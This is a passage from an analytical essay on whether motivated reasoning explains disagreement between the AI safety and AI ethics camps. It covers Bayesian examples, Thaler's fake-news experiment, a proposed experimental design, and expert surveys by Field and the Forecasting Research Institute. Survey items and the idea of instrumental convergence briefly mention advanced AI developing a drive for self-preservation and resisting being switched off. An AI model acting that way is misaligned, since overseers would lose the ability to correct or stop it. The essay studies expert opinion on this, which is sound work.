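*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that the two standard kinds of experiment on political bias often fail to isolate it. In one, researchers describe the same methods as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to either a friendly or an unfriendly source. Both changes affect how plausible the information seems as well as whether people want to believe it, and an unbiased person should respond to plausibility.

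For example, a reader might be 90% sure that language models cannot plan ahead. She hears about a new study and, before learning its result, thinks there is a 70% chance that it is sound. For simplicity, suppose that a sound study always gets the right answer and an unsound one is right half the time by chance.

If the study finds that models can't plan, the chance of a sound study with this result was 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, and the chance of an unsound one with this result was 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. She should now be 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.15), or about 81%, confident that the study is sound. If it finds that models can plan, the same calculation gives 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.15), or about 32%.

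So she should rate identical methods at 81% if the result supports her belief and 32% if it contradicts it. Anyone would doubt bathroom scales that showed a gain of thirty kilos overnight, and her reasoning is the same, even though it looks like bias. She may have been wrong to start at 90%, but we can't tell that from her response to the study.

Differences in trust can produce equally large disagreements. Suppose three readers each think there is a 30% chance that a new model can do a week's work unaided, and then the company that made it announces that it can. To decide what to believe, each reader has to estimate how likely the company was to announce this if it was true, and how likely if it was false. If *p* is the reader's starting probability, *t* the chance of an announcement if the claim is true, and *f* the chance if it is false, her new probability should be:

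*p* × *t* / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

For Reader A this is 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), which is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 66%.

| Reader | Starting probability | Chance of announcement if true | Chance of announcement if false | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 90% | 20% | about 66% |
| B | 30% | 90% | 80% | about 33% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 80% | about 21% |

Reader A thinks the company rarely claims things it can't do. Reader B thinks the company needs to impress investors and would probably make the announcement either way, so the news hardly changes her belief. Reader C thinks a company with such a model would often keep quiet about it, to avoid regulators or get ahead of its rivals, while a company without one would be eager to pretend it had one, so she takes the announcement as evidence against the claim.

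A and C started with the same estimate, read the same sentence, and ended 45 points apart. Each of the three drew the right conclusion from her own view of the company, so none of them is biased.

A motive could still have influenced Reader B's choice of 80%. She may have chosen it because she remembers several announcements that came to nothing, or because she despises the company's founder. Her final 33% is the same in both cases. We could learn more by asking her for both estimates before any announcement and checking them against how often the company has claimed things it couldn't do. We could also ask how far she trusts a critic who sells books about the failures of AI. If she makes a large allowance for the company's interests and none for the critic's, she should be able to say why.

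People who trust a source equally can also end up further apart after hearing from it if they start from different probabilities. Suppose two new readers both accept Reader A's estimates of how the company behaves, but one starts at 5% and the other at 60%. After the announcement, the first should be at about 19% and the second at about 87%, so the gap has grown from 55 points to 68. Both gave the news the same weight, though an onlooker might think the first reader was refusing to accept it.

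To diagnose bias, we therefore need evidence that all unbiased people would respond to in the same way, whatever they believe and whomever they trust. Disagreement between the two camps over other evidence doesn't by itself show bias.

### A message that carries no information

The reader who was 90% sure that models can't plan had good reason to rate the study differently depending on its result, because she thought one result much more likely than the other. If she had thought both results equally likely, her rating should have stayed at 70% either way. Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, used this fact to design an experiment on motivated reasoning.

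One of Thaler's questions was about murder in the United States. He told participants that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president. He then asked them to guess the rate in 2016, choosing a number they considered equally likely to be too high or too low, which is called the median of their beliefs. Suppose a participant answers 50.

A computer then randomly chooses one of two sources, "True News", which is always right, or "Fake News", which is always wrong. Without knowing which it chose, the participant sees a message that the real answer is greater than 50, or that it is less than 50, and has to say how likely it is that the message came from True News.

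An unbiased participant can't learn anything about the source from this message. She has just said that the answer is equally likely to be above or below 50, so in her view True News and Fake News were each as likely to say "greater" as "less". If she gave True News a 50% chance before she saw the message, she should still do so afterwards. But a Republican who would like to believe that crime rose under Obama will trust "greater" more than "less" if she lets that wish affect her. A Democrat with the opposite wish will do the reverse.

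Participants earned points towards a $10 bonus under a rule that rewarded them for accurately reporting their trust. Someone who thinks the two sources equally likely gets 75 points by saying 50%. If she exaggerates and says 90%, she gets 99 points when the message is true but only 19 when it is false, an average of 59.

Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 with workers from Amazon's online labour market, and kept the 987 Americans who passed his attention checks. They answered questions on nine political topics, including climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination. On average, they rated messages that suited their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6). The bias appeared on eight of the nine topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Participants' trust in messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the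 centre of the United States, fell in between. A year later, Thaler repeated the experiment with new participants and got the same main results.

People also trusted Fake News more than True News on political questions, by 6 points, but not on neutral ones. This makes sense if people have let their wishes influence them for years, because their guesses will then tend to be wrong in the direction they prefer. The false message says the answer lies even further in that direction, while the true one says it lies in the other direction.

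Thaler considered several other explanations, one of which was that participants were cheering for their party and not expressing real trust. But when he asked half of them to guess again after the message, they were more likely to move towards messages that suited their party, which people who were only cheering would have had no reason to do. Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that people guessed hastily at first, thought again when they saw the message, and shifted towards what they had believed all along. He found no sign that they thought longer about welcome messages, as they spent 14.6 seconds on those and 14.8 on unwelcome ones.

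A nine-point bias is modest and would not by itself make one person expect transformative AI in five years and another in fifty, but small biases can add up. Suppose someone gives welcome messages a 54.5% chance of being true and unwelcome ones 45.5%, when both deserve 50%. Every message, welcome or not, then raises her odds on the answer she prefers by a factor of about 1.2. After ten independent messages, her odds would be about six times what they were, although she had learned nothing, and a belief that started at 30% would stand at about 73%.

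This calculation probably exaggerates the danger, since it assumes the bias repeats at full strength each time. Real news also contains information, which should pull her back towards the truth, and Kunda would expect her to give up the belief once she could no longer make a respectable case for it. But many people in both camps read about AI every day, so the bias has had far more than ten chances to affect them.

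### How to run the test on the two camps

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested members of the two camps for motivated reasoning about AI. Thaler's method would suit the purpose, because it needs only questions with numerical answers that the participants don't already know. It could work like this:

1. Recruit people by their priorities alone. Ask them to divide $100 million between work on present harms and work on catastrophic risks, and choose 100 people who strongly favour each. Don't ask what they think about AI progress.
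2. Test a recent model and keep the results secret. A question might be, "Out of 100 programming jobs that take a person a week, how many did this model finish without help?" Prepare nine questions of this kind and a few neutral ones.
3. Write down and register which answer each camp is expected to prefer. The simplest prediction is that the safety camp will prefer high numbers and the ethics camp low ones.
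4. Ask each participant for a guess that she considers equally likely to be too high or too low. Suppose an ethics researcher says 30, a safety researcher says 60, and the real answer is 45.
5. Let a computer choose a truthful or a lying source at random for each participant. The truthful source would tell the ethics researcher "more than 30" and the safety researcher "fewer than 60". The lying source would say the opposite.
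6. Ask each participant how likely it is that her message is true, and pay her under the same rule as before.
7. Within each camp, compare the average trust in "more" with the average trust in "fewer". Then do the same with the neutral questions as a check.

The two researchers' guesses differ by 30 jobs, but this doesn't affect the comparison because each message is relative to the participant's own guess. Their opinions of AI companies don't affect it either, because the messages come from a computer program that tells the truth or lies at random. If the ethics researchers trusted "fewer" more than "more", neither different starting beliefs nor a low opinion of the industry would explain it.

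A hundred people from each camp, answering nine questions each, would be enough to detect a bias as large as the 9-point one in American politics. If their answers varied as much as those of Thaler's participants, the standard error for each camp would be about 1.8 points. Showing that one camp was more biased than the other would take more people, because the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, and a difference of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance.

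The hardest step is predicting what people want to be true. A safety researcher may want AI to be powerful because she has staked her reputation on it, but also want it to be weak because she wants her children to survive. An ethics researcher may want a model to fail at programming but want facial recognition to improve, because that would make her warnings about surveillance more urgent. If opposite wishes cancelled out, the experiment would find no bias even though wishes were affecting people's judgments. The researchers could partly check for this by looking at people's mistakes, as Thaler did. If participants trusted messages that took them further from the truth, but only on the AI questions, they would probably have a directional goal, even if nobody had predicted it correctly.

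The test would also miss some forms of bias. It covers only questions that the experimenters can already answer, and people have more freedom to believe what they like about 2035. Because it leaves out AI companies, it can't show whether someone's distrust of them is motivated. And if it did find a bias in either camp, that would be evidence about how people keep their beliefs, not how they formed them.

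## Whether each camp's priorities depend on its capability beliefs

Before asking about anyone's motives, we can check whether each camp's argument needs its belief about AI capabilities. If the conclusion doesn't follow without the belief, the belief could be driving the priority. If it still follows, a consistent person who changed her mind about AI would have no reason to change her priority. This only tests the arguments people give, and people can be inconsistent or have unstated reasons.

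### Safety without a date

Häggström's case for worrying about AI includes two claims about capabilities: that a machine able to overpower humanity is possible, and that developers could build one fairly soon. In 2016, Etzioni and Bostrom's defenders debated whether the case for worry holds without the second claim.

In March 2016, the professional association AAAI asked 193 of its fellows, on Etzioni's behalf, when we would achieve superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. None expected it within 10 years, 6 expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 expected it in more than 25 years, and 20 said "Never". Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

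Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni's survey had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a breakthrough was near, and he suspected that expert surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell said that by the same logic we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

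In his published response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an insult to Bostrom and agreed that claims about AI risk should rest on data. He didn't explain why a danger should be treated as nonexistent because it is distant.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the logic. The 54 people who said "more than 25 years" did not contradict anything Bostrom's argument requires. Etzioni would have had a stronger case relying on the 20 who said "Never", because the argument does require superintelligence to be possible. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* acknowledges that people can dismiss the risk by arguing that superintelligence is impossible, but calls the claim surprising when it comes from AI researchers.

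Other safety advocates of the time also expected a long wait. The World Economic Forum article *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicted that human-level machines would arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect. It argued that research should start anyway because making such machines safe would take several decades. In Nautilus, the philosopher Toby Ord treated AI as a possible existential risk while citing a survey that gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing human workers at every task by 2061.

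This argument rests on a belief about how long preparation takes instead of a belief about dates. Suppose preparation takes 30 years, and someone thinks superintelligence is probably 50 years away but has a 10% chance of arriving within 30 years and a 20% chance within 40. Work that starts today has a 10% chance of finishing too late. Waiting ten years to start doubles that chance to 20%.

People can reject this without any view on dates. *AI Risks*, a 2023 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks the dangers will not be sudden and that we will have time to change course. If Brooks is right, we can wait for the warning signs. Dafoe and Russell's best answer is a story from physics. In September 1933 Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard thought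 of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert can be badly wrong about how much warning we will get, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

The case for prioritizing AI safety depends on believing that superintelligence is possible. It doesn't require fast progress, though it is weaker if progress will be gradual enough to give plenty of warning. Timelines matter more to what the safety community asks for. According to Häggström, shorter timelines and the lack of a convincing plan for alignment have persuaded much of that community that research is no longer enough and that developers may also have to slow down. He has also become less keen on arguing from the interests of future generations, because he thinks that if AI might kill everyone within years, it is simpler to say so.

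### Ethics without the doubt

Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors made the ethics camp's case in a DAIR Institute statement replying to the pause letter in March 2023. They listed three harms that were already happening: companies exploiting workers and taking massive amounts of data, synthetic media reproducing oppression and polluting public information, and a few people gaining power over everyone else. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for their products' outputs. They also wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, such as gig workers and people who developed post-traumatic stress from filtering a chatbot's outputs.

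These concerns do not depend on AI staying weak. A worker traumatized by filtering violent text has the same claim on her employer whether or not a later model can run a laboratory. Schneier and Sanders similarly describe the ethics camp's concerns as far older than modern AI.

But Gebru and her co-authors also said that our concern should not be "imaginary 'powerful digital minds'", which does depend on a belief about capabilities. If such minds were coming in ten years, they wouldn't be imaginary, and Gebru and her co-authors would need another reason to set them aside. Häggström makes the same point about the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, who called existential risk a ghost story. He accepts that there is a strong case for spending the money elsewhere if she is right, but says it is a mistake to try to silence people who work on existential risk if she is wrong.

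The ethics camp's conclusion that governments should stop these harms therefore holds however capable AI becomes, but its conclusion that they should stop listening to warnings of catastrophe mostly depends on AI's future capabilities.

The DAIR statement gives other reasons that might support the second conclusion. It says that talk of powerful machines shifts responsibility away from the companies that build them, and that the race to build larger systems is a choice made for profit, not something everyone else must adapt to. These claims could be true even if superintelligence were near, but they would then be reasons to stop companies from building it, which is much of what the safety camp wants. The statement also warns that exaggerated claims lure people into trusting chatbots uncritically. That harm does depend on what AI can do now, because uncritical trust does less damage when chatbots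 are more reliable.

### Does a duty to the worst off settle it?

Even if we owe most to the people who are worst off, what we should do for them depends on what AI will be able to do. A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill the poorest people too, so if catastrophe is likely enough, preventing it may be the best thing anyone can do for them. Some people would defend the ethics camp's priorities by saying that our duty to the worst off doesn't depend on what AI can do later. Prunkl and Whittlestone come close to this defense, but they don't claim that the duty is independent of AI's capabilities.

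A different duty, the duty to stop harming people, is harder to outweigh. If a factory is poisoning a village's well, the owner has to stop, even if a flood might drown the whole valley next year. Companies that exploit or discriminate against people likewise have to stop, whatever anyone forecasts about AI. Schneier and Sanders argue similarly that even people who fear AI will kill us should demand that it not profile and exploit us now.

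This tells the factory owner what to do, but it doesn't help a charity that can pay for only a new well or a flood barrier. The camps face the charity's problem whenever they compete for the same money or the same hour of a minister's time. To solve it, they need a way to compare a certain harm with an uncertain one.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a foundation can fund only one of two programmes. One would certainly save 5,000 people, say by fixing faulty AI systems in hospitals. The other would remove one hundred-thousandth of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people. Maya thinks the chance of that catastrophe is 1%, and Tom thinks it is 20%.

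The usual way to compare the programmes is by expected value, which means multiplying the number of lives by the probability of saving them:

- Maya: 8 billion × 0.01 × 0.00001 = 800 lives
- Tom: 8 billion × 0.20 × 0.00001 = 16,000 lives

Maya should fund the hospitals and Tom should fund the work on catastrophe, although he thinks it would only lower the risk from 20% to 19.9998%. If he convinced her that the chance of catastrophe was 20%, she should switch, so her belief is driving her priority.

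Now suppose the foundation counts only demonstrated harms, meaning those that have already happened and can be documented. The catastrophe programme then scores zero whether the risk is 1% or 20%, so the foundation funds the hospitals even if Tom convinces everyone there of his forecast.

Counting only harms that have already happened has some justification. Auditors can count deaths in hospitals, but nobody can measure whether a programme has removed one hundred-thousandth of a risk. A foundation that accepts such numbers can justify almost anything by predicting a large enough disaster. However, the rule leaves us unprepared for anything unprecedented, including extinction, which nobody would survive to document. The rule also excludes only forecasts, so if an AI system does a new kind of damage, that damage counts from then on.

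Even when people choose by expected value, a change of belief often doesn't change which programme they should fund. In this example, the two programmes are equally good when the chance of catastrophe is 5,000 / (8 billion × 0.00001), or 6.25%. Maya and Tom choose differently only because their beliefs fall on opposite sides of that number. Two people who put the chance at 7% and 90% should fund the same programme.

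The break-even point moves when we change the other assumptions:

| Assumption | Break-even chance of catastrophe | Maya (1%) funds | Tom (20%) funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.25% | Hospitals | Catastrophe |
| The programme removes only one millionth of the risk | 62.5% | Hospitals | Hospitals |
| Each hospital patient counts four times, because the patients are the worst off | 25% | Hospitals | Hospitals |
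| Each hospital patient counts 16 times | 100% | Hospitals | Hospitals |
| Future people count too, so 8 trillion lives are at stake | 0.00625% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

The second row is roughly Andrew Ng's position, if he thinks early work on advanced AI achieves very little. In the third and fourth rows, someone gives more weight to the worst off. A forecast of 30% would still change that person's priority at a weight of four, but no forecast can change it at a weight of 16.

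In the last row, the safety camp's priority responds to forecasts almost as little as the ethics camp's does under the demonstrated-harm rule. If Maya counts enough future people, she should fund the work on catastrophe at a 1% risk, and still fund it if new evidence cuts her estimate to 0.1%. The argument in *the basic argument for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, requires only a 1% chance that within a decade we develop technology we can't be confident of surviving. Some sceptical forecasters also call a 1% risk high. A commenter on the post replied that there was little or no evidence that such technology was possible in the near future, and that today's language models lack abilities it would need. The commenter was right to attack that premise, because lowering the chance from 20% to 2% would still leave it above the 1% the argument requires.

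The chance of catastrophe also depends on more than capabilities. It is roughly the chance that AI becomes powerful enough, multiplied by the chance that it then destroys us. Maya could have reached her 1% estimate in two ways. She may think there is a 2% chance of such AI and a 50% chance of disaster if it comes. If a breakthrough then raised the 2% to 40%, her estimate of the risk would rise to 20%, and she should switch to Tom's programme. Or she may already think there is a 40% chance of such AI, but only a 2.5% chance that people would lose control of it. Even certainty that it was coming would then raise her estimate only to 2.5%, and she should stay with the hospitals.

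A capability belief can drive someone's priorities if she weighs catastrophes by their probability, has to choose between the two kinds of work, and is close enough to her break-even point for the belief to change her choice. It can't if she counts only demonstrated harm, gives overwhelming weight to the worst off or to future generations, or thinks that powerful AI would be easy to control. Some people in both camps hold such views, so when they argue about how soon powerful AI will arrive, the answer wouldn't change what they do.

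### People who don't fit the pattern

Capability beliefs don't settle priorities, since some well-known people expect powerful AI soon but don't put catastrophe first, or doubt it will come soon but don't put present harms first. The table gives the dates of the statements used to classify them, because views on AI change quickly.

| | Present harms first | Catastrophe first |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects very capable AI soon** | No clear public example | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (September 2026) |
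| **Doubts that it is near** | Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors (March 2023) | Stuart Russell (2016); two writers for the World Economic Forum (2014); Gary Marcus, in part (2026) |

Hubinger is a typical member of the safety camp. After his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him as evidence that people in the industry sincerely believe in this risk.

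Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, is harder to assign to either camp. He signed the pause letter, and explained in *The Open Letter Controversy* that he didn't think these models were close to artificial general intelligence but that they could still "rip apart our social fabric". About two months later, he did not sign a shorter statement that called for reducing "the risk of extinction" from AI, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023).

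He worries partly because he thinks so little of the technology. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* he said his immediate concern was "mediocre AI", which is unreliable but used everywhere. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* he wrote that governments had begun to use unreliable systems in war, which might kill thousands or even millions of people. He partly blamed people who had said general intelligence was near, because he thought they had made governments eager for the technology. If language models became reliable, this worry should shrink, while the safety camp's would probably grow. Another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *slopworld 2035 the dangers of mediocre ai*, takes the idea further with a story in which AI "dumber than us" destroys humanity through hype, greed and overconfidence. The writer says the story probably won't come true, and generally dismisses the usual tales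 of doom.

Marcus doesn't deny that far more capable AI is possible. In December 2025 he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for general intelligence and said nobody can really align them (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). In a New Year interview with the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제, he said he didn't expect AI to wipe out humanity, but that it could realistically do serious harm through bioterrorism or military misjudgment.

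Gary Marcus's statements from autumn 2026 bring him closer to the ethics camp. In September he wrote that superintelligence would presumably arrive eventually, but he called the prospect of extinction by 2030 a fantasy that had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He said he had never seen a sophisticated account of how even a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. On 5 October he warned that AI would cost lives and that companies could not regulate themselves (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). His *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, published on 24 October, listed fake pornography, scams, disinformation, surveillance, the theft of artists' work and a recent wave of hacks. Most of these harms fit the concerns of Gebru and her co-authors. Marcus belongs in the catastrophe column only if "catastrophe"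 includes mass death in a war as well as extinction.

Russell and the World Economic Forum's writers are clearer cases, at least for their time. They warned that AI could wipe out humanity, though they expected AI capable of this to be a long way off. But they argued only that the danger deserved work now, not that it deserved more work than discrimination.

It is harder to name someone who expects very capable AI soon and still puts present harms first. People who expect a great deal of AI but oppose slowing it down don't qualify. Schneier and Sanders quote the technology investor Reid Hoffman, who wanted to meet our challenges by accelerating technology. Häggström places the investor Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen in a camp whose greatest fear is that caution and regulation will hold back the benefits of AI. Neither discrimination nor extinction is the main concern in these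 statements, which date from 2023 and 2024. But they show that people can have high hopes for AI without making safety their priority. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and thinks it will be easy to control will see every year of delay as a loss.

A person could rationally be in the empty cell. Maya would be there if she expected powerful AI soon but thought it would be easy to control. Someone could also be there because enough other people were already working on catastrophe, since two researchers who agree about both capabilities and values can still divide the work between them. Prunkl and Whittlestone say they chose their subject, the medium- and long-term effects of fairly ordinary AI, mainly because others had neglected it.

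### What the exceptions show

The exceptions show that people can hold these priorities without the usual beliefs, but the beliefs may still make a difference to most people. Similarly, some vegetarians avoid meat for their health and don't care about animals, but we can't infer from them how many other vegetarians would go back to meat if they stopped caring about animals.

Russell and Bostrom justified their safety work without assuming fast progress, which weakens the suspicion that people in the safety camp had to believe in it to justify theirs. But many in the camp have since shortened their timelines, and their existing commitment to the cause may have made the shorter forecasts easier to accept. To find out, we would need to know whether people with no stake in the cause shortened their forecasts as much.

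The empty cell is also weak evidence. All five explanations predict that few people will be in it, and a list of famous names would probably miss those few. People become famous in this dispute by signing letters and attacking the other side, and a researcher who expects superintelligence by 2035 but tests hiring software for bias has little reason to do either.

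## How closely beliefs and priorities go together among experts

Surveys can show how common each combination of views is. Two studies have looked closely at what AI experts believe and how worried they are. Neither recruited from the ethics camp, so they are better evidence about why experts disagree over catastrophe than about why some put present harms first.

### Two views of AI in a survey of 111 experts

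For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to about 1,090 people in machine learning and AI safety, and 111 replied. Most recipients had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Most of the safety researchers who replied came from ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey and where Field was a fellow. He defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

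Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For six of these statements, the table gives the share of respondents who agreed, then the average rating in each group.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
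| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers stand out on most of these, but there were very few of them. Their averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven answered.

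Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always switch off a misbehaving AI. Others expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. He calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

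The statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about was "highly correlated with other beliefs", according to Field. This is only limited evidence that capability beliefs and priorities go together, because the statement combines a belief about when AGI will arrive with a judgment about whether to worry. Stuart Russell would presumably have disagreed with the statement in 2016, although he expected a long wait. People who agree with it and also say that the risks are overstated may just be giving the same opinion twice. Field asked when people wanted AGI to be built, but not when they expected it.

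The statement about existing methods is a better measure of a capability belief, because it doesn't mention worry. Safety researchers were much more inclined than the others to think these methods could produce AGI, as we'd expect on the standard view. The industry group fits that view less well. Its members were slightly less likely than academics to dismiss AGI as too far away, but slightly more likely to call the risks overstated. There seem to have been only 14 of them, so this could easily be chance.

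Many respondents also held views that seem to conflict. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% agreed both that AGI is too far away to worry about and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, since the two shares, 77% and 42%, add up to 119%. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI. One respondent wrote that the real danger was "slow structural harms to society", such as fake news and rising inequality, and another was more worried about unethical corporations than about evil AI. Both sound like members of the ethics camp, but Field had no category for them.

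### Unfamiliarity with safety research

Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety research. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. It is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

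In Field's survey, the least concerned experts were the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Among those who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concluded that some experts may doubt the danger because they haven't read the research, rather than because they reject its premises.

The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. About 25 people knew scalable oversight fairly well, so the 15% of them who agreed that we could always turn AIs off were about four people. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average rating was too low. If all seven were among the 25, leaving them out raises the share to about 22%. That is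 still below 41%, but the gap shrinks from 26 percentage points to 19, and it depends on four people.

Concern could also lead to familiarity with AI safety ideas, since people read about what worries them. Someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy has little reason to look up instrumental convergence. Machine learning researchers could likewise say that critics of machine learning know less about it, and Field found that the more concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning ideas.

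One part of the survey could have shown whether beliefs or priorities came first. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. People became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Field took this to suggest that the two worldviews are robust. But only 87 people got that far, about 22 per reading, so he could have detected only a large effect. And few people would expect a five-minute reading to change a researcher's mind about her own field.

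At least four of the five explanations fit these results. Field's respondents may worry less because they expect less of AI, or they may have adopted the view of AI that suits their work. The safety researchers may have applied for a safety fellowship because they were already worried. People who read the safety literature may trust it more than others do. Respondents judged whether a risk was "worth worrying about" without saying how probable they thought it was, so their answers don't show how probable a risk must be to worry them either.

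### Eight weeks of argument

In a 2022 forecasting tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and generalist forecasters disagreed about the risk of extinction and hardly persuaded each other. Critics said the forecasters hadn't understood the arguments. In April and May 2023, the institute tried to find out why experts disagree by giving a smaller group much more time to argue with each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

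They recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Many came recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work and paid for the project.

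The debate lasted eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarize the other's view and look for questions whose answers might change their minds. They also argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organizers gave the sceptics extra reading and arranged for them to question experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The sceptics should have become more concerned if exposure to the arguments for worry were enough to change their minds.

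After the debate, the skeptical group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had barely risen, from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Only one of the six cited something like an argument about risk in general, which was how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Three said that governments and the public had started to take the danger more seriously since the release of GPT-4. They had learned this from the news, so the debate probably had even less effect than the change in the medians suggests.

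In a survey at the end, each group could describe the other's main arguments in much the same terms that group used, so misunderstanding isn't a good explanation for why so few people changed their views. For example, the concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and the sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was an unsolved technical problem.

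It is also not unusual for such a debate to convert few people. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked on joint projects with their opponents. When asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

### How to measure a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know which events by 2030 would change people's minds about the risk of catastrophe. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The researchers then calculated what each participant's estimate of the risk should be if the answer was "no".

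Each question received a score for how much a person would expect to learn from the answer. The score is low if the event in question would change her mind completely but she thinks it will almost certainly not happen, or if she thinks the event is likely but it wouldn't change her mind.

To calculate the score, we first need a measure of how uncertain someone is. If she thinks the probability of catastrophe is *p*, her uncertainty, which mathematicians call entropy, is:

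*H*(*p*) = −*p* × log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

Her uncertainty is 0 if she is certain either way, and 1 if she thinks the chance is 50%. The score is the percentage of her uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove. An answer that told her for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would score 100%.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good question for each group. Their example of a sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance of catastrophe. She finds a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would raise her forecast to 3.37%, and a "no" would lower it to 0.41%. If she is consistent, these must average out to her present forecast, and they do:

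0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1%

Her uncertainty is 0.0808 now. It would be 0.2126 after a "yes" and 0.0384 after a "no", so the average she should expect is:

0.2 × 0.2126 + 0.8 × 0.0384 = 0.0732

That is about 9% less than she started with, so the question scores about 9%.

Their concerned participant starts at 25%, and also finds a question with a 20% chance of a "yes", but this time a "yes" is good news. It would lower her forecast to 6.2%, while a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Her uncertainty is 0.8113 now, and the average she should expect afterwards is:

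0.2 × 0.3353 + 0.8 × 0.8776 = 0.7691

This question scores about 5%.

The researchers chose these numbers to match their results. When they took each person's single best question, the median score was 9.5% for the sceptics and 5.3% for the concerned group. Nobody had used this measure on a debate about AI before, so it is hard to say whether these scores are low. But the sceptics' expected changes had to be small in absolute terms. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for her whole 0.1%.

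### The question that would close 5% of the gap

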